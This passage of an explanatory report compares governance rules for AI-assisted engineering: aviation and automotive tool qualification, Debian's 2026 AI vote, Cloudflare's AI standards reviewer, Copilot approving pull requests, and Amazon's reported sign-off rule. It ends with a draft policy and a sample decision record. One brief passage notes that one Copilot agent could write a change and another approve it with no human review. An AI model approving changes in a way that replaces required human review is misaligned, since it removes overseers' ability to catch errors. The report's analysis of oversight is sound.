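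A tool whose output varies may still qualify. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only of deterministic tools, meaning those that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. The US Federal Aviation Administration interpreted this less strictly in its Order 8110.49, which let a tool count as deterministic if the applicant showed that every possible variation in its output was correct. By that test, five differently worded but valid derivations of O(log n) would be acceptable. A model that recommends the hash table in 12 runs and the tree in 8 would fail, unless either structure would meet the service's needs. Sampling a chatbot's answers also cannot show that *every* possible output is correct.

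Under ISO 26262, an argument from past use covers only the version that people used, which makes updates harder to deal with. A team that has validated one version of a hosted model would need to keep using that version and get the vendor to promise not to change it. Otherwise, the team can't know whether its validation still applies.

Qualifying the tool that checks a design usually takes less work than qualifying the model that proposed it. A benchmark script or timing analyser is a fixed program that the team can keep for ten years and use to test proposals from any model or person. But a timing analyser can't show that the model left out a better design, or that the deadlines in the requirements are wrong.

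### Debian's vote

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers maintain. In August 2026, its developers voted on eight policies for generative AI, plus "none of the above". The proposals in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) ranged from an outright ban to acceptance with conditions. Voters ranked the options, and Debian counted the votes by comparing the options in pairs. According to the tally from Debian (2026), 425 of the 1,045 developers voted, or about 41%.

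The winning policy neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and they are responsible for its quality and legality. They are encouraged, but not required, to disclose that they used AI. The policy beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126 and its closest rival, which had stronger wording on disclosure, by 203 to 148. The two texts also differed in several other ways, so the result doesn't isolate voters' views on disclosure.

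The outright ban would have changed the project's Social Contract, so it had to beat "none of the above" by three to one. It lost by 257 to 144. A milder ban would have barred AI output from direct contributions but let people use AI to research, analyse and criticise. It beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost to the winning policy by 251 to 139. A ban on AI output doesn't necessarily cover AI advice, and under this one a developer could still have asked a model to compare a hash table with a tree, as long as a person wrote the contribution.

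In *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, Pogorelec (2026) objects that the policy depends entirely on human review and adds no new check. Pogorelec cites an analysis by the security company OX Security, which found that AI-written code was no worse line for line than human code, but that there was more of it, and that reading and testing were the first things teams cut under pressure. Reviewing everything gets harder as the number of patches grows. Two of the policy's clauses are more concrete: contributors shouldn't give outside AI services confidential material, such as undisclosed security flaws, without explicit authorisation, and they should discuss large automated changes beforehand, with a named human answering for them.

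In a message quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, the policy's author suggests revisiting it "in two years or so". Commenters there contrasted Debian with GCC, a widely used compiler project whose policy, as one of them quoted it, is to decline legally significant contributions that contain AI-generated content. Another asked how GCC would know that a contribution contained any. The best reply was that the rule is about liability. If a court later finds that AI-written code infringes someone's copyright, the project can show that it had refused such code and that the contributor broke the rule. So a ban can serve a legal purpose even when nobody can detect violations, but it does little for the quality of a design.

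### Cloudflare's automated standards

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery and security infrastructure, uses AI to check code and designs against written standards. *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* (Reimann) describes a collection of more than 60 documents. Each area, such as security or the Rust language, has an owner who gives final approval to new standards. Each requirement is either a SHOULD or a MUST.

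Once a new standard is approved, the AI reviewer can flag code that departs from it, but only as advice. After a separate decision to enforce the standard, the reviewer withholds its approval or blocks the change, depending on severity, when code breaks a MUST requirement. This gives teams time to adapt and gives the standard's owner a chance to notice a badly written rule before it stops people's work.

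The reviewer flagged about 230,000 deviations in a few months and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them (7%). A second agent reviewed nearly 600 design documents from May 2026, over about 3,200 runs. It rated 6% of its findings critical, 65% major and 29% minor. Catching a design mistake before anyone writes code is probably more useful than catching it later, so the second agent is the closest of these examples to a check on trade-off analysis.

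These figures all measure activity, so they don't show how many of the 230,000 flags were correct, how many violations the reviewer missed, or whether outages became rarer. The agent's severity rating isn't evidence that a finding matters. Cloudflare uses ordinary checking programs for language rules that can be tested mechanically. These programs take milliseconds where the AI takes minutes, and they are far more predictable. A sensible division would give the AI the requirements that need interpretation and let people decide whether to override it.

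The standards are limited by the judgement of the people who wrote them. A rule such as "state the expected share of each type of request" would have exposed the guess in the invented reply, while "use a hash table for lookups" would have enforced the wrong design.

### Copilot's approvals

Many software projects require at least one approval before anyone can merge a change. Since September 2026, GitHub's AI tool, Copilot, has been able to give that approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the feature as a public preview. Copilot now assesses in every review whether the change is ready, but the assessment alone doesn't count towards the required approvals. Administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that does count. This option is off by default, and a repository's administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's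 approval, as they would a person's.

Copilot adds a check if a project requires two approvals and reserves one for a person, but if only one is required, a change can go through without any human review. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A project that combines the two features might let one Copilot agent write a change and another approve it, and both might miss many of the same problems. Under DO-178C, using an AI approval in place of a required review would raise the question of whether the tool must be qualified. Ordinary software has no such rule, so an administrator decides whether to accept the AI approval.

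A team can use the path limits to let Copilot approve changes to documentation and translations, but not to the folder that holds its design decisions or to any code whose failure would be expensive.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) cited a briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times*, that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce services, wrote in an email that new safeguards would include sign-off by more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes.

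Amazon disputed the coverage in a public correction on 11 March, according to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter often critical of the company. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon rejected both the link between the outages and AI coding tools and the suggestion that it was tightening rules specifically for AI-written code. The same article cites reports of a 90-day period in which engineers on the affected systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Such measures could apply to every change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

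According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. If that information came from the AI tool, the incident is a good reason for rules to cover AI advice as well as AI code. A senior engineer who reviews only AI-written changes would not see a human-written change based on a chatbot's wrong answer.

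Amazon later revised what it expects of its software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) mainly argues that outcomes matter more than which tools people use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, likewise describes a shift towards results for customers and away from how much AI engineers use. The guideline covers people's roles, so it neither confirms nor replaces the reported sign-off rule. It could still affect how carefully people check AI output, because an engineer whose manager counts AI use has a reason to accept more of that output than the evidence supports.

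### What each kind of rule can prevent

These organisations use five kinds of rule, often in combination.

| Rule | What it can prevent | Main cost | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI output entering the work, if people comply | The loss of useful help, and effort spent on suspicion | People use AI and keep quiet about it |
| Disclosure | Readers mistaking AI claims for a colleague's own findings | A few minutes per document | Every document carries the same label |
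| Named responsibility | Confusion about who must decide and who answers for a mistake | Time from experienced people | The person signs without reading |
| Required evidence | Unsupported claims deciding a design | Hours or days of measurement | The attached test doesn't bear on the claim |
| Automated enforcement | Repeated breaches of rules that software can check | Building the checker, delays and false alarms | People write whatever satisfies the checker |

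Sign-off is probably the easiest of these to overload. Suppose a department makes 200 AI-assisted changes a week and has eight senior engineers, who must each approve 25. At half an hour per change, that takes each engineer 12.5 hours a week, or about a third of their working time. If they can spare only two hours, each change gets less than five minutes. Every change will still have a signature, and managers may believe that reviews are as thorough as before. Limiting sign-off to changes that could cause a serious outage would give the engineers time to read them.

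An "AI-assisted" label becomes less useful as AI use spreads, and readers learn almost nothing from it once nearly every document has one. While the label is rare, it may prompt a closer look, though it can also make reviewers reject sound work. A more specific disclosure, such as "The model supplied the latency figures, and nobody has measured them", would remain useful however common AI use became.

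A rule that requires evidence for claims suits trade-off analysis better than the other rules do, because it applies equally to claims from people and from models. If a colleague or a model guesses that range queries are rare, either guess needs a count from the logs. But the evidence can be irrelevant, as when someone attaches a benchmark of single lookups to a claim about range queries. The rule therefore works best when a named engineer also has to check that the evidence supports the claim.

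Automated checks can confirm that a decision record has a log attached or that the test script runs, but they are much less able to determine whether last month was typical.

### Missing evidence of effect

None of these organisations' accounts shows that a rule led to fewer bad designs. The regulators' texts rest on professional principles, the ACEC report on interviews, and Cloudflare's account on counts of flags. Even without a controlled trial, a team may have good reasons to name a responsible engineer, but the claim that any of these rules makes AI-assisted engineering safer is still a prediction.

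Simply comparing outages before and after a new rule gives only weak evidence that the rule works. Companies tend to introduce rules after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably be better anyway. Suppose serious outages at a site occur at random, averaging two a month, and management adds a sign-off rule after a month with six. The next month will have fewer than six about 98% of the time, even if the rule does nothing.

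Cloudflare could run a better test because it moves each standard from advice to enforcement separately. It could choose the dates at random and check whether related incidents fell after each move, compared with standards that were still advisory. People would also need to check a random sample of changes, including some with no flags, to find out what the AI missed. Smaller teams could plant known errors in a few comparisons, which would at least show whether reviewers catch more of them under the new rule.

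### A one-page rule for AI-written comparisons

The following draft names who is responsible, requires evidence, and requires disclosure only where it helps the reader. A team would need to adapt it to its contracts and any licensing rules.

1. **Scope.** This rule applies whenever an AI model has written a comparison of designs, or supplied claims for one, and someone will use it to make a choice. It doesn't apply to spelling or layout. Decisions in the lowest row of our stakes table need only items 2 and 4.
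2. **Prohibited inputs.** Do not give an outside AI service passwords, keys, personal data or undisclosed security flaws. Do not give it a client's confidential material without the client's written permission.
3. **Evidence.** Every claim that could reverse the choice needs its own evidence:
   - *Growth rate:* a derivation that the responsible engineer has followed, stating what n means and which case the bound covers.
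   - *Speed, memory or strength:* a test or calculation under realistic conditions, with the method and raw results.
   - *Workload or other context:* a log, a written requirement or the name of someone who knows.
   - *Priority:* a limit or weight that the responsible engineer wrote down before reading the recommendation.
   - *Recommendation:* the claims above. The model's confidence and a second model's agreement do not count.

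An organisation's rule for AI in engineering work can require engineers to mark any claim that lacks its evidence as "unverified", and to postpone the decision if that claim could reverse the choice. One named engineer should make the decision, with the time and authority to reject the comparison and the ability to defend the choice without mentioning the AI. An AI's approval does not replace this engineer's. The team should record the alternatives, the choice, the reasons that decided it, the evidence, and any AI claims that turned out wrong, and save the prompt, the full reply and the model version. It should tell the client about the AI's role if the contract or regulator requires it. Each decision should have a review date and a list of facts that would reopen it. Every quarter, someone from another team should pick five records at random and repeat one check from each. The organisation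 should review the rule itself within a year.

For the service with 10 million records, a completed record might look like this. The measurements are invented.

> **Choice:** We chose a balanced search tree over a hash table and a hash table with a sorted index.
> **Responsible engineer:** [name]
> **Deciding evidence:** Range queries made up 2% of last month's requests. On the test server, a full scan of the hash table took 96 ms, over our 50 ms limit. The tree's slowest request took 12 ms.
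> **Priorities:** Speed and cost have equal weight, as agreed with the product manager before we asked the AI. The tree scores higher than the hash table with an index as long as speed's weight is below 0.57.
> **AI's role:** It suggested the sorted index and drafted the test script. It also claimed that range queries were too rare to matter, which we disproved using the log.
> **Unverified:** We didn't verify recovery time after a crash. It couldn't reverse the choice, because all three designs reload from the same snapshot.
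> **Review:** 1 June, or sooner if the number of records doubles or speed becomes more important than cost.

The entry under "unverified" is worth rechecking when someone reviews the record. A hash table with an index has to rebuild two structures after a crash, so it might well take longer to recover than the tree. Slower recovery would only strengthen the case for the tree here, but the stated reason is wrong, and a reviewer who reads only the headings in the quarterly check would miss the error.
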